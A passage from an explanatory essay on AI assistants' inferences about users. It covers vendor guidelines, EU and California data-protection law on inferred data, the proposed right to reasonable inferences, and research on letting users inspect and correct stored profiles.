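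This default works like a base rate. It saves most people from saying that they want a polite email. But it will be wrong more often for people with unusual goals, and they may not realise that the assistant made an assumption, so stating assumptions matters most for them.

The October update also extended OpenAI's guidance on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania. OpenAI says the model should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or harmful ideas. Anthropic gives Claude almost the same instruction. OpenAI updated the Spec again on 18 August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

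In October 2025, OpenAI was also using an inference about distress without necessarily putting it into words. If part of a conversation showed signs of acute distress, ChatGPT could switch to a model that OpenAI considered better suited to it. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but users who didn't know about the switching had no reason to ask, and those who did ask could learn the model's name without learning that the system had judged them to be distressed. There may be good reasons not to tell someone who is already upset about such a judgement, but the user then has little opportunity to correct an inference about a sensitive matter.

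The Spec commits OpenAI to safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI, and it treats sending sensitive user data to an outside tool as a side effect that the assistant should minimise. In one example, a user gives her income and social security number to find out whether she qualifies for a tax credit. A website has instructions for putting both in a web address, but the assistant should look for a safer source. The same reasoning should apply to sensitive guesses. A shopping agent that suspects Nadia is pregnant could search for fragrance-free lotion without sending the word "pregnant" to the shops it visits.

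Google's rule that Gemini should avoid unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters depends on the subject, while Anthropic's rule covers claims about mental states and motives on any subject. The remark that Alice feels obliged to keep working clearly falls under Anthropic's rule, but someone could argue that it is an ordinary observation about her job and so falls outside Google's. A guess that a user owns an expensive car would break neither rule, even if the only evidence is a weekend rental.

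### From instructions to behaviour

None of these documents shows how assistants actually behave. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and usually aims to write it up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour. Askell and Carlsmith admit that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI also acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI's Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how well six of the company's models follow its Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 parts of it. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 Instant, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

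The model that did the grading also received the highest score. That score may be fair, since people had checked the scoring guidelines against sample replies, but a grader from another company would have made the ranking more convincing. The older models were also tested on rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. The test has fewer than three conversations for each part of the Spec, so it provides little evidence about any single rule, and the overall scores don't measure how often a model stated a guess about a user as fact.

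When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved its behaviour on claude.ai, but that result concerns safety in general. To test the rule on mental states, researchers could give a model several hundred messages like Alice's, with and without the rule in its prompt, and count the replies that attribute an unstated feeling to the user. They would also need to include messages with real signs of mania, because a model could get a perfect score on the first set by never expressing concern about anyone.

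## What legal rights do people have over inferences about them?

Data protection law gives people rights they can take to a regulator or a court, whereas users have little power to enforce the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI set for their assistants and can rewrite at any time. But legislators designed most of these rights for facts that a company collects, such as an address or a purchase, and the rights work less well for conclusions the company draws itself.

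Most duties under the EU's GDPR fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For an ordinary chatbot account, the controller is normally the provider.

### Is an inference personal data?

Information about Alice's fever is *personal data* under the GDPR because it relates to an identifiable person, the account holder. The assistant's conclusion that she feels pressure to work while ill is less obviously personal data.

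In YS (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union took a narrow view of what counts as personal data. Applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see an internal memo in which an official recorded facts about them and analysed how the law applied. The Court held that the facts were personal data but the legal analysis was not. The right of access exists so that people can check whether data about them are correct and lawfully used, and in the Court's view an applicant couldn't check a legal analysis in that way.

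The Court took a broader view of personal data in Nowak (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked for his script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. Opinions and assessments count if they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect. An examiner's comment meets all three tests because it describes the candidate's performance, is meant to evaluate him and can affect his career.

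The conclusion about Alice looks more like the examiner's comment than the official's legal analysis, because it describes her state of mind and the assistant uses it to decide what she should promise her manager. So a saved inference about an account holder is probably personal data in most cases.

It is less certain whether the reasoning behind an inference is also personal data. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), find inconsistencies both in the Court's judgments and in the views of the Article 29 Working Party, the group of European regulators that advised on data protection until 2018. In a shorter account of their work, they explain that the Working Party counted even unverifiable inferences as personal data but left open whether the process that produced them also counted. A General User Model stores a written rationale with each proposition about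 its user. The user could probably demand the proposition, and she would have a good, though weaker, argument for demanding the rationale.

Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that even when an inference counts as personal data, people have weaker rights over it than over data they supplied. They call inferences "economy class" personal data, and think the argument over definitions distracts from this bigger problem.

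### When an inference is sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, political opinions or religion, or data about their health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. It does not list age, gender or income, although people often suffer discrimination because of them.

When Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote, legal scholars disagreed about whether ordinary data become sensitive because someone could infer a sensitive trait from them. Some thought the answer depended on the intention of whoever held the data. In one example, a pizzeria's records of orders delivered to a drug treatment centre become health data only if the pizzeria means to learn about its customers' health. Others required a reliable link between the data and the trait. The EU's General Court had refused to assume that someone who worked for a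 member of the European Parliament shared the member's politics.

The Court of Justice has since rejected much of this. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A name isn't sensitive by itself, but the Court held that Article 9 covered the data because readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from it.

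In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court added that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not looking for it. In Lindenapotheke, a 2024 case, the Court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines that need no prescription as health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else.

Under these rulings, a provider that saves "User is pregnant" after Nadia's questions about nausea, lotion and cheese can't avoid Article 9 by saying it was only 80% sure. Article 9 can also cover an entry that doesn't name a sensitive trait. For example, a note that a man's husband likes jazz reveals the man's sexual orientation. If the model that labelled the donated ChatGPT memories missed such entries, its figure of 7% in the special categories is too low.

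Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that data should count as sensitive even if a company neither intends to infer a protected trait nor can do so reliably, because it can treat someone badly on a false assumption as easily as on a true one. They also recognized that almost any data would then become sensitive once somebody found a way to infer a protected trait from them. A literal reading of the rule might require an assistant to obtain explicit consent before answering a question about cheese, if the question could reveal something about the user's health. A workable reading would have to distinguish answering the question from using it to build a health profile, but the wording of Article 9 of the GDPR gives little guidance on how to do this.

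### Seeing an inference and correcting it

Under Article 15, Alice can ask the provider for a copy of her personal data and ask why it is processed, who receives it and, if it didn't come from her, where it came from. This works for at least some inferences, since the participants who donated their ChatGPT memories had obtained them under European law. The right to take data to a competing service is narrower. It covers what the user provided, so Alice could move her messages but not necessarily the conclusions the provider drew from them.

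Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and the right to have incomplete data completed, "including by means of providing a supplementary statement". Correction suits facts, such as whether a user owns an SUV. If an assistant has recorded that she does because it missed the word "rental", she can show that she doesn't.

The right of rectification is harder to apply to opinions, as Nowak illustrates. The Court said that exam candidates can't use the right to correct wrong answers after the exam. They can use it if the examiners mixed up two scripts, lost some of the pages, or recorded comments that didn't reflect the examiner's actual evaluation. Candidates can therefore insist on an accurate record of the examiner's opinion, but not on a better opinion. By the same reasoning, a provider could correct an entry about Alice that came from someone else's messages but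 refuse to change one based on a poor reading of her own, on the ground that the entry accurately records what its system concluded.

The wording of an entry therefore affects the user's rights. Suppose Nadia isn't pregnant and her questions were about her mother's chemotherapy. The entry "User is pregnant" is false, and the provider has to correct it, but "Messages suggest that the user may be pregnant" could still be a fair description of her messages. The second entry is more honest, but she has a weaker claim to have it corrected. She could argue that the GDPR also requires controllers to keep data up to date where necessary, and that once she has explained about her mother, the entry no longer reflects what the provider knows.

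Forecasts are hard to correct in time. If an assistant records that Ben will probably abandon his marathon plan in the third week, nobody can show this is wrong before then, and by that point a correction is of little use to him.

The supplementary statement suits these cases better because nobody has to decide who is right. Ben could add that he stopped his earlier plans because of shin splints, and Alice could add that she offered to send the handoff because it would take five minutes. Wachter and Mittelstadt report that the Working Party took a similar view, that people can "rectify" even a prediction by supplying information that would change it. In its guidance on AI, the UK regulator has advised organisations to label such outputs as statistically informed guesses and to record their provenance, so that nobody mistakes them for facts.

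But Article 16 ties completeness to the purpose of the processing, so a provider might argue that its note about Ben is already complete enough for choosing a training plan. The article also doesn't specify how much weight the provider must give his statement. If the provider files Ben's explanation somewhere the model never reads, he will have exercised his right without affecting what the model infers about him. A later section covers how products handle corrections.

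### Objecting to the use of an inference

A user who can't prove an inference wrong may still be able to stop its use. Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object, for reasons to do with their own situation, when a controller relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground for processing data without consent. The controller then has to stop unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests. If someone objects to direct marketing, the controller always has to stop using their data for it.

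The right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR doesn't depend on whether an inference is accurate. Nadia could object to a correct note about her pregnancy because she shares a tablet with someone she hasn't told. But the right applies only under some of the legal grounds a provider can choose. If the provider treats memory as necessary to perform its contract with her, Article 21 doesn't apply. If it relies on consent, she can withdraw her consent instead. Two people with the same complaint may therefore need different procedures, and they would have to read the privacy policy to find out which.

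### When an inference leads to a decision

People have stronger rights when software makes important decisions alone. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement, give their point of view and contest the decision.

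In the 2023 case on SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling closed much of a gap that had let companies avoid the rules on automated decisions fairly easily. Previously, a credit agency could say that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The same reasoning could apply to an assistant's provider. If it sold lenders an estimate of how reliable its users were with money, and the lenders mostly followed the estimate, the provider couldn't easily claim that it had decided nothing.

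Dun and Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, concerned what a person can find out about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be a sufficient explanation. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

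The credit assessor also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company can't refuse disclosure on that ground alone. It has to show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

None of this helps Alice with her email, since an apologetic draft has no legal or similarly significant effect. Even where Article 22 applies, Wachter and Mittelstadt doubt that the right to contest achieves much, and fear it will prove an "empty shell". A challenge can succeed only if the decision broke some standard. If a lender used correct data and no discrimination or lending rule forbids its reasoning, it can refuse the loan again after the customer contests the decision.

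### California

California's privacy law explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour, attitudes, intelligence or abilities. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see inferences that a business generated internally. A business may withhold inferences that are trade secrets, but it has to show that they are.

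Other parts of the law give people fewer rights over inferences. Holder (2020), in *What We Don't Know They Know*, pointed out that the law limits some rights, including the right to delete, to information that the business collected from the consumer. A user who has her messages about cheese deleted may therefore be unable to demand that the business also delete its conclusion that she is pregnant.

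A right to correct inaccurate information took effect in 2023, after Holder wrote. It helps people correct false inferences, but they still have the least control over inferences that are accurate and unwelcome, the kind that made some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants uncomfortable.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Does an inference count as personal data? | Usually, if it relates to an identifiable person | Yes, if a business draws it to create a profile |
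| Can the person see it? | Yes, subject to other people's rights and trade secrets | Yes, subject to trade secrets |
| Can she correct it? | Yes, if it is inaccurate | Yes, if it is inaccurate |
| Can she add a statement? | Yes, if the data are incomplete | Yes, up to 250 words, if a business refuses to correct health information |
| Can she have it deleted? | Yes, in certain circumstances | Not under the main right to delete, which covers data collected from her |
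| Does the purpose affect whether sensitive data get extra protection? | No, according to the Court's 2023 ruling | Yes, the right to limit their use doesn't apply if the business isn't inferring characteristics |

California also amended its definition of personal information in 2024 to clarify that such information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. The law could therefore cover the numbers inside a model as well as written memories, though it is hard to see how a user would correct those numbers. Separate regulations on automated decisions give people notice, access and some rights to opt out when software replaces human judgement in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Businesses that already use such software have until January 2027 to comply.

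### What the EU may change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, one of which would have narrowed the definition of personal data. As White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, data would not necessarily have counted as personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual. This change would have mattered more to a company that buys profiles without names than to a provider that knows whose account it is looking at.

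The Commission also wanted to change Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, the article would no longer have been a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states had dropped this change by March 2026, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) notes with approval.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that they want to simplify how organisations respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests, which could affect how easily people get access to their data. They also support an exception, with safeguards, for sensitive data used in developing and operating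 AI systems. That exception might resolve the problem in the example of Nadia's cheese, but it would reduce her protection.

The most disputed provision concerns the legal ground for using personal data in AI. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb interprets the text as making almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", because the company's legitimate interest would automatically prevail. Rudl describes the provision more cautiously in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), saying that companies could train AI on personal data where they have a legitimate interest, but that the GDPR's existing legal grounds would remain and people would have a right to object. noyb doesn't consider that right a real safeguard, since people already have it.

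None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must agree its own position before negotiations can begin. Rudl reported that it planned to do so in February, but on 7 December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that talks in the Parliament had paused because its largest political group was divided.

In 2024, a taskforce of European data protection authorities concluded that ChatGPT's outputs about people have to comply with the GDPR's accuracy rule, and that warning users about possible errors isn't enough. Schrems's group filed complaints in 2024 and 2025 over a public figure's wrong date of birth and a false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children. Those complaints are about what a chatbot tells anyone who asks. A false memory that an assistant stores about a user and reveals only to her does less damage to her reputation,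 but it can affect every answer she gets.

### The right to reasonable inferences

Most existing rights focus on the data that go into a system. Wachter and Mittelstadt want the law to focus more on the outputs. Their proposed *right to reasonable inferences* would require a data controller to justify high-risk inferences before drawing them on a large scale, and would let people challenge the results.

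An inference is high-risk if it invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, or is likely to. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and someone uses it to make an important decision. As in Article 22, an important decision is one with a legal or similarly significant effect, but here a human may make the final decision.

Wachter and Mittelstadt are inconsistent about whether an inference has to meet both conditions, which makes a large difference for assistants. Their 2018 summary requires both, and so does one passage of the 2019 article. The article's detailed proposal requires only one of the two, because they think requiring both might set the threshold too high.

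| Inference | Private or damaging | Hard to verify and used for an important decision | High-risk if either is enough | High-risk if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia is pregnant, in an assistant's memory | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A borrower will default, in a lender's file | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| A user likes Nirvana, in an assistant's memory | No | No | No | No |

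Most of what an assistant remembers is never used in a loan or job application. If both conditions were necessary, the right would cover very little of it and would exclude most of the sensitive entries.

For a high-risk inference, the controller would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. Suppose a health insurer wants to use Ben's abandoned training plans to predict his medical costs. It would have to justify using his conversations with an assistant about running, explain why giving up a marathon should affect what he pays, and provide evidence that people who give up such plans have higher medical costs. Even with excellent evidence of higher costs, the scheme could still fail because Ben's chats were not an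 acceptable source.

Controllers would also have to disclose whether they use proxies for sensitive traits, such as a postcode that largely reveals ethnicity, and any links people wouldn't expect, such as a credit rating based on clicking behaviour. Wachter and Mittelstadt don't want companies alone to judge how invasive their methods are. They would apply the duty only to methods used "at scale", so that companies can still test whether a method works.

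The later challenge would work differently for facts and forecasts. In the paper's examples, a company has inferred that Jessie owns a home and that Jade will default on a loan within five years. Jessie can prove that she rents, and both sides benefit from the correction. Jade can't disprove the prediction, but she can challenge the company's published reasons by arguing that the data are irrelevant or incomplete, or that the method is unreliable. The company would have to consider her objection, but it wouldn't have to change its prediction.

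### Objections to the proposal

A lawyer could argue that European law already provides most of this right. The GDPR requires fairness, accuracy and a specified purpose, and controllers must assess high-risk processing in advance. Its non-binding recitals recommend sound statistical methods for profiling. Since 2019, the Court of Justice has extended Article 9 to indirect inferences, applied Article 22 to credit scores and required meaningful explanations of automated decisions.

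Wachter and Mittelstadt anticipated part of this. They think "fairness" in the GDPR has mostly meant transparency, and that companies define their purposes too vaguely for the purpose rule to limit them. The newer cases weaken their claim that people have little insight into automated decisions, but the explanation in Dun and Bradstreet came after the refusal, and only because a customer went to court. A duty to show that an inference is relevant and reliable before using it would still add protection, particularly when the decision isn't fully automated.

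"Reasonable" is also vague. The divorce detector described earlier is right about 27% of the people it flags. That might be reasonable for deciding whether to show someone a link to legal advice but clearly unreasonable for deciding whether to tell their bank, so no single accuracy threshold could cover both uses. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that standards still need work and may have to differ between sectors. They cite as a precedent a German law that required credit scorers to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, prohibited scores based only on an address, and required scorers to tell people when they used addresses. Those rules are no longer in force, but they show that legislators can make the idea fairly specific for one industry. It would be harder to do this for an assistant, because its conversations cover so many subjects.

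The demand for reliability could lead to more intrusion, because a company can't measure how often it is right about a private matter without learning the truth. The divorce detector flags 670 of every 10,000 users. To estimate how often its flags are right, to within about four percentage points, the company would need to scan some 6,000 accounts to find about 400 flagged users, then ask those users whether they were getting divorced. About 290 of them wouldn't be. Measuring how many divorces the detector misses would mean asking even more people, because only about one in 470 unflagged users is getting divorced.

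Testing on volunteers, as Zaman and Garimella did, could reduce this problem, because nobody else has to reveal anything. But volunteers may differ from other users, so the result might not apply to everyone. I think the objection also partly supports the proposal. If a company can't test its pregnancy detector without asking thousands of people about their pregnancies, it doesn't know whether the detector works, which is a good reason not to use it.

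Companies may reply that their inferences and models are trade secrets. Wachter and Mittelstadt treat trade secrecy and the freedom to conduct a business as serious legal barriers. But the three justifications don't require a company to publish its model. The insurer could explain why it uses Ben's running history and how often its forecasts are right without releasing any code. A regulator could inspect the rest in private, as in Dun and Bradstreet.

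Free expression is a harder objection to answer. People are generally free to form opinions about others, and to share many of them, without first proving that they are reasonable. The objection is especially strong in the United States, where the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont restriction on the marketing use of pharmacy records in 2011 and indicated that creating and sharing information can be speech. A defender of the right can answer that it lets the controller keep its opinion and requires only reasons and a hearing. That answer works better for a lender's secret score than for a journalist's prediction about a minister, so any such law would need an exception for public debate. The answer might not satisfy an American court, since forcing a company to explain itself can also restrict its speech.

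### A saved memory

The donated ChatGPT memory about a user's fear of failure is probably personal data. A version of the right that required only one condition to be met would probably cover it, since few people would want a colleague to read it.

The data might be an acceptable basis for the inference if the user had asked for career advice, because the assistant would be using what she said for the reason she said it. The entry could be relevant when she is weighing up another job offer, but it has no obvious relevance to a recipe or a holiday plan. A provider that gave its purpose as "personalisation" would leave the entry's relevance unclear, which is the sort of vagueness that Wachter and Mittelstadt criticise.

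Reliability would be the hardest requirement for the entry to meet. The provider would need evidence that its system can tell a lasting fear from nerves about one decision, and users' agreement with the description would be weak evidence because of the Barnum effect. An entry limited to her worry about a particular job offer in March would pass much more easily.

If she challenged the original entry, the provider could neither prove nor disprove it. The natural remedy under existing law would be to let her add her own account to it. Deleting the entry would often be simpler, and the provider would lose little. A lender has an interest in keeping an accurate prediction that a customer dislikes, but the provider has no obvious comparable interest in remembering someone's fear of failure against her wishes.

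The proposal is also harder to apply to this memory because Wachter and Mittelstadt had in mind systems that a company builds to infer particular things, such as creditworthiness. An assistant can infer almost anything, so no provider could justify every inference in advance. A provider could justify categories of inference, for example by testing how often the assistant's memories about health or emotions are right and refusing to save the kinds that are often wrong. That would be a real improvement, but it wouldn't establish whether the particular sentence the user objects to is justified.

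### A guess within one reply

The guess that Alice felt under pressure may last only as long as it takes to write her email. The GDPR sets no minimum duration for personal data, so a guess about an identifiable user could count even if it lasts only a few seconds. In practice, though, by the time Alice asks for a copy, the network's activity is gone and the provider has nothing to send or correct.

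If the provider saved every passing guess in case someone asked, users could access those guesses, but the provider would hold a detailed psychological record of every user. This would work against Alice's privacy. The GDPR's recitals also advise controllers not to keep data merely to answer possible requests.

If the assistant tells a user about a guess it has made about her, the remark becomes part of the chat history. She can request a copy or ask for a correction as long as the provider keeps the chat.

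The right to reasonable inferences wouldn't usually cover an assumption about the tone of an email, because such an assumption has no significant legal effect and is hardly a serious invasion of privacy. A guess that Nadia is pregnant would be different, but the provider could still justify it only in general terms, by testing how its model treats users who ask similar questions. Being able to say in her next message that the question was about her mother would help Nadia more than any form or hearing.

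Neither existing law nor the proposal deals well with small effects that accumulate. Chen and colleagues' chatbot cut two days from a supposedly low-status user's itinerary, which no court would treat as comparable to a refused loan. If an assistant made similar assumptions in hundreds of answers about travel, courses and salaries, the total effect on a user could be larger than that of losing a €10 phone contract. But she would have no single decision to contest, and perhaps no saved entry to correct. A regulator could detect the pattern by sending the same requests from matched accounts and comparing the answers, which an individual user can't practically do.

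## How can users correct or add to a profile, and does the correction hold?

Nadia could correct the pregnancy mistake in one sentence, by telling the assistant that her mother is having chemotherapy, and the next answer would probably take this into account. For the correction to last, the system also has to save what she said, change its earlier conclusion, and use the new conclusion when she asks for a recipe three months later. A product can do one of these without the others, so a user may see the right entry on her memory page and still get answers based on the wrong one.

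Researchers were already working on this problem in the 1990s, mainly for teaching software, which keeps an estimate of what each student knows.

### Profiles that keep their evidence

A user model is *scrutable* if the user can examine what it contains, where that came from and how it affects the system's behaviour. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, developed a way of storing user models for this purpose. In ERCIM's *Human Computer Interaction*, she explains that the model keeps the sources of each belief about the user, so the interface can show users what those beliefs are and why the model includes them.

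Personis, a software framework designed for scrutability, stores evidence about a user and interprets it only when a program requests information about that user. A filter selects the evidence this program may see, and a function called a resolver turns that evidence into an answer. In Nadia's case, the store would hold her three questions and her later remark about her mother. If the resolver gave priority to what people say about themselves, the answer would be that she probably isn't pregnant. Nobody would have to find and overwrite an old conclusion, as they would with the memory entry "User is pregnant", which doesn't include the evidence behind it.

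Such tools are of little use if people don't open them. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* describes Tutor, a system by Czarkowski and Kay that added or left out parts of a lesson to suit each student. Of 113 registered students, 29% explored how it had adapted the lessons, and 27% of those, about nine students, checked what it had included or left out.

In a later version, each adapted page had a link, "How was this page adapted to you?", to an explanation that showed included text in green and omitted text in red. Of the five people who tested it, three needed help to find the link, and one never worked out how to reach the profile, although a message had told everyone that they could change it at any time. Most of the five understood the explanation once they got to it. The profile contained only the students' own answers to a few questions, so a profile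 full of inferences would presumably be harder to follow.

### Disputing an estimate

An *open learner model* shows students the software's estimate of what they know, and some versions let them dispute it. In *Student Preferences for Editing, Persuading, and Negotiating the Open Learner Model*, Mabbott and Bull let students change the estimate directly, try to persuade the system to change it, or negotiate with the system.

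Kerly and Bull (2008), in *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, tested whether negotiation adds anything to inspection. Their program, CALMsystem, asked 25 children aged 10 and 11 about six science topics. It kept two scores from 0 to 1 for each topic, one for the child's confidence and one for the program's estimate of the child's knowledge. After each answer, the program updated its estimate with

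new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × result

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets how quickly old answers lose influence. With α at 0.3, an estimate of 0.2 rises to 0.44 after one right answer and to 0.61 after two.

All the children could see their own score and the program's estimate, and could change their own score. Half of them also had a chatbot that pointed out when the two disagreed. A child could then change her own score, ask the chatbot to justify the program's estimate, or ask for more questions to show what she knew. In one published exchange, the chatbot explained that the child had got three of four questions on evaporation wrong. The child asked for more questions and answered two correctly, and the program raised its estimate from low to good.

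The gap between the two scores, added up over the six topics, fell by an average of 1.35 with the chatbot and 0.45 without it. The median reductions were closer, at 0.93 and 0.55, so a few children with large changes account for much of the difference. Children without the chatbot answered more questions (an average of 51 versus 35), so extra practice doesn't explain the chatbot's advantage.

Kerly and Bull treat a smaller gap between a child's self-assessment and the program's assessment as a sign of more accurate self-assessment, which assumes that the program was roughly right. A child who gave in to a persistent chatbot would also have closed the gap. An earlier system, Mr Collins, protected against this by keeping the two assessments separate. Kerly and Bull explain that students could change their own assessment whenever they liked but had to negotiate to change the system's.

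Two more questions can settle a dispute about someone's knowledge of evaporation, but Alice can't take a test to show that she feels no pressure to work while ill. An assistant could still borrow the idea of keeping separate records of its own guess and her account, so that neither overwrites the other without a trace.

### Editing what assistants store

Recommender systems, which choose products or films for people, can also keep profiles in ordinary sentences. Kim, Shah and Wang (2026), in *Not Yet in the Profile*, point out that this makes personalisation easier for users to understand and correct. A user can change "prefers fantasy" but would struggle to edit a list of numbers.

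Today's assistants let users read and delete what the assistant remembers, and Claude also lets them rewrite it. But ChatGPT's summary can leave details out, so a user may be unable to find the conclusion she wants to change. With Gemini, the evidence for a conclusion may lie outside the chat. The father it mistook for a golfer could correct the mistake, but Gemini would still have access to his hundreds of golf-course photos.

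OpenAI's published tests of its new memory don't measure how often an inference stays corrected after a user has rejected it.

### Controls at three points

Monteiro and colleagues argue that a single opt-out, the usual control in consumer assistants, doesn't fit their participants' different complaints. They propose separate controls at three points in the life of an inference.

| Point | What the user can do | Complaint it addresses |
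|---|---|---|
| Generation, when the system draws the inference | Accept or reject it before it affects later answers | The system mistook a task for a fact about the user |
| Retention, while the system stores it | Correct or withdraw it, restrict its use, or let it expire | It is wrong, private or out of date |
| Transmission, when the system passes it on | Approve each recipient and purpose | Someone else would use it for a purpose the user never intended |

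One participant had brainstormed ideas for a course called "acting for business", and the system concluded that they were interested in acting. Rejecting this inference at the first point would have kept it out of later conversations. Restriction suits accurate inferences that the assistant may need but the user wants to keep from others, such as the one about unpublished research. Expiry suits inferences about temporary situations. If the assistant has correctly inferred that Alice feels pressure to work through a fever, the note should expire when she recovers.

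Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, give a broader argument for expiry. People forget most of what others tell them, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. Computers keep everything unless someone designs them to delete it. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether users feel or do better with expiry dates.

All three controls depend on provenance, the record of which messages an inference came from. Seeing those messages helped participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study decide whether to correct or restrict an inference. On a shared account, a user may see from the messages that someone else wrote them. Provenance also matters in a dispute with the provider. Dorri and Zwick describe a provider that answers a complaint by quoting archived chats, while the user has no comparable record.

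But keeping the evidence for an inference conflicts with letting the inference expire. If the system deletes Alice's messages when the inference lapses, nobody can later check why it wrote her an apologetic email. If it keeps them, it can draw the inference again. A provider could keep the messages in an archive that Alice can search but the assistant can't, although she would have to trust the provider to keep the assistant out of the archive.

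Using the controls also takes a lot of attention. Monteiro and colleagues' system made about two inferences per message, so someone who sends 20 messages a day would have about 40 to accept or reject. Some participants also wanted to approve every action by an outside tool, which Monteiro and colleagues warn could become an untenable burden. Default settings for whole categories, such as relationships, would take less effort, but participants' opinions within each category varied too much to justify banning any category.

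A sensible compromise would be for the assistant to ask users only about inferences that are sensitive or about to change an answer, and to let the rest expire by default. Nobody has tested this, or the full scheme, on people trying to get something else done. The participants had spent an hour thinking about inferences before they said which controls they wanted. Only nine or so students looked closely at Tutor's adaptation, so few people may use those controls in practice.

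### What one denial should do

A correction is evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which it should change a belief. Suppose an assistant is 80% confident that Alice feels pressure to work, and she says she doesn't. Suppose also that people are 20 times likelier to deny such an inference when it is false than when it is true. The 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the inference, and the denial divides those odds by 20:

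4 ÷ 20 = 0.2

Odds of 0.2 correspond to a probability of 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%, so the assistant should now conclude that Alice probably feels no pressure.

The result depends on how informative the denial is.

| How many times likelier a denial is if the inference is false | Belief after one denial, starting from 80% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 100 | 4% |

A user's denial of a plain fact, such as having a daughter, belongs at the bottom of the table or below it. In the earlier example of an unusual fear of failure, a denial was only four times as likely if the inference was false as if it was true, so a denial like that would lower the belief here to 50%.

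If Alice repeats her denial, the assistant shouldn't divide by 20 again. Her second statement mostly has the same cause as her first, so it adds little evidence unless she gives a new reason.

The system also has to record which evidence it has already counted. Suppose 20% of people in Alice's position feel such pressure, and her messages multiplied the odds by 16, from 0.25 to 4, which is how the assistant reached 80%. Her denial brings the odds down to 0.2. If a background process rereads the old messages and counts them again, the odds rise to 0.2 × 16 = 3.2, and the estimate climbs back to 76%, although Alice has said nothing new.

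Deleting the entry can be worse. If this also deletes the denial but leaves the old messages, the system starts its next review from the base rate and returns to 80%. A lasting correction therefore has to record that Alice rejected the inference and which messages the system based it on.

### Old answers that return

A language model doesn't usually do this arithmetic. It reads the saved notes and the conversation, which may contain both the old conclusion and the correction. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a user states a preference, changes it, and then asks for the current one.

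In one conversation, a user said that visual learning suited them best and later that they preferred reading. Towards the end, they mentioned that visual was an earlier choice and "no longer current". When asked about the user's preference, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still answered "visual". Guo and colleagues then compared conversations with the same messages in a different order. Moving the reminder about the old preference closer to the question raised Qwen's share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either order.

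Qwen hadn't lost the new preference. When it gave an old one, a probe of its internal activity still assigned the current preference an average probability of 84.8%. The trouble lay in selection. A model's *attention* determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next one, and on the failures more of it went to the old values. Guo and colleagues show with a simplified model how several old values can win together. If the current value gets twice as much attention as any old one, but there are three old ones, its share is only

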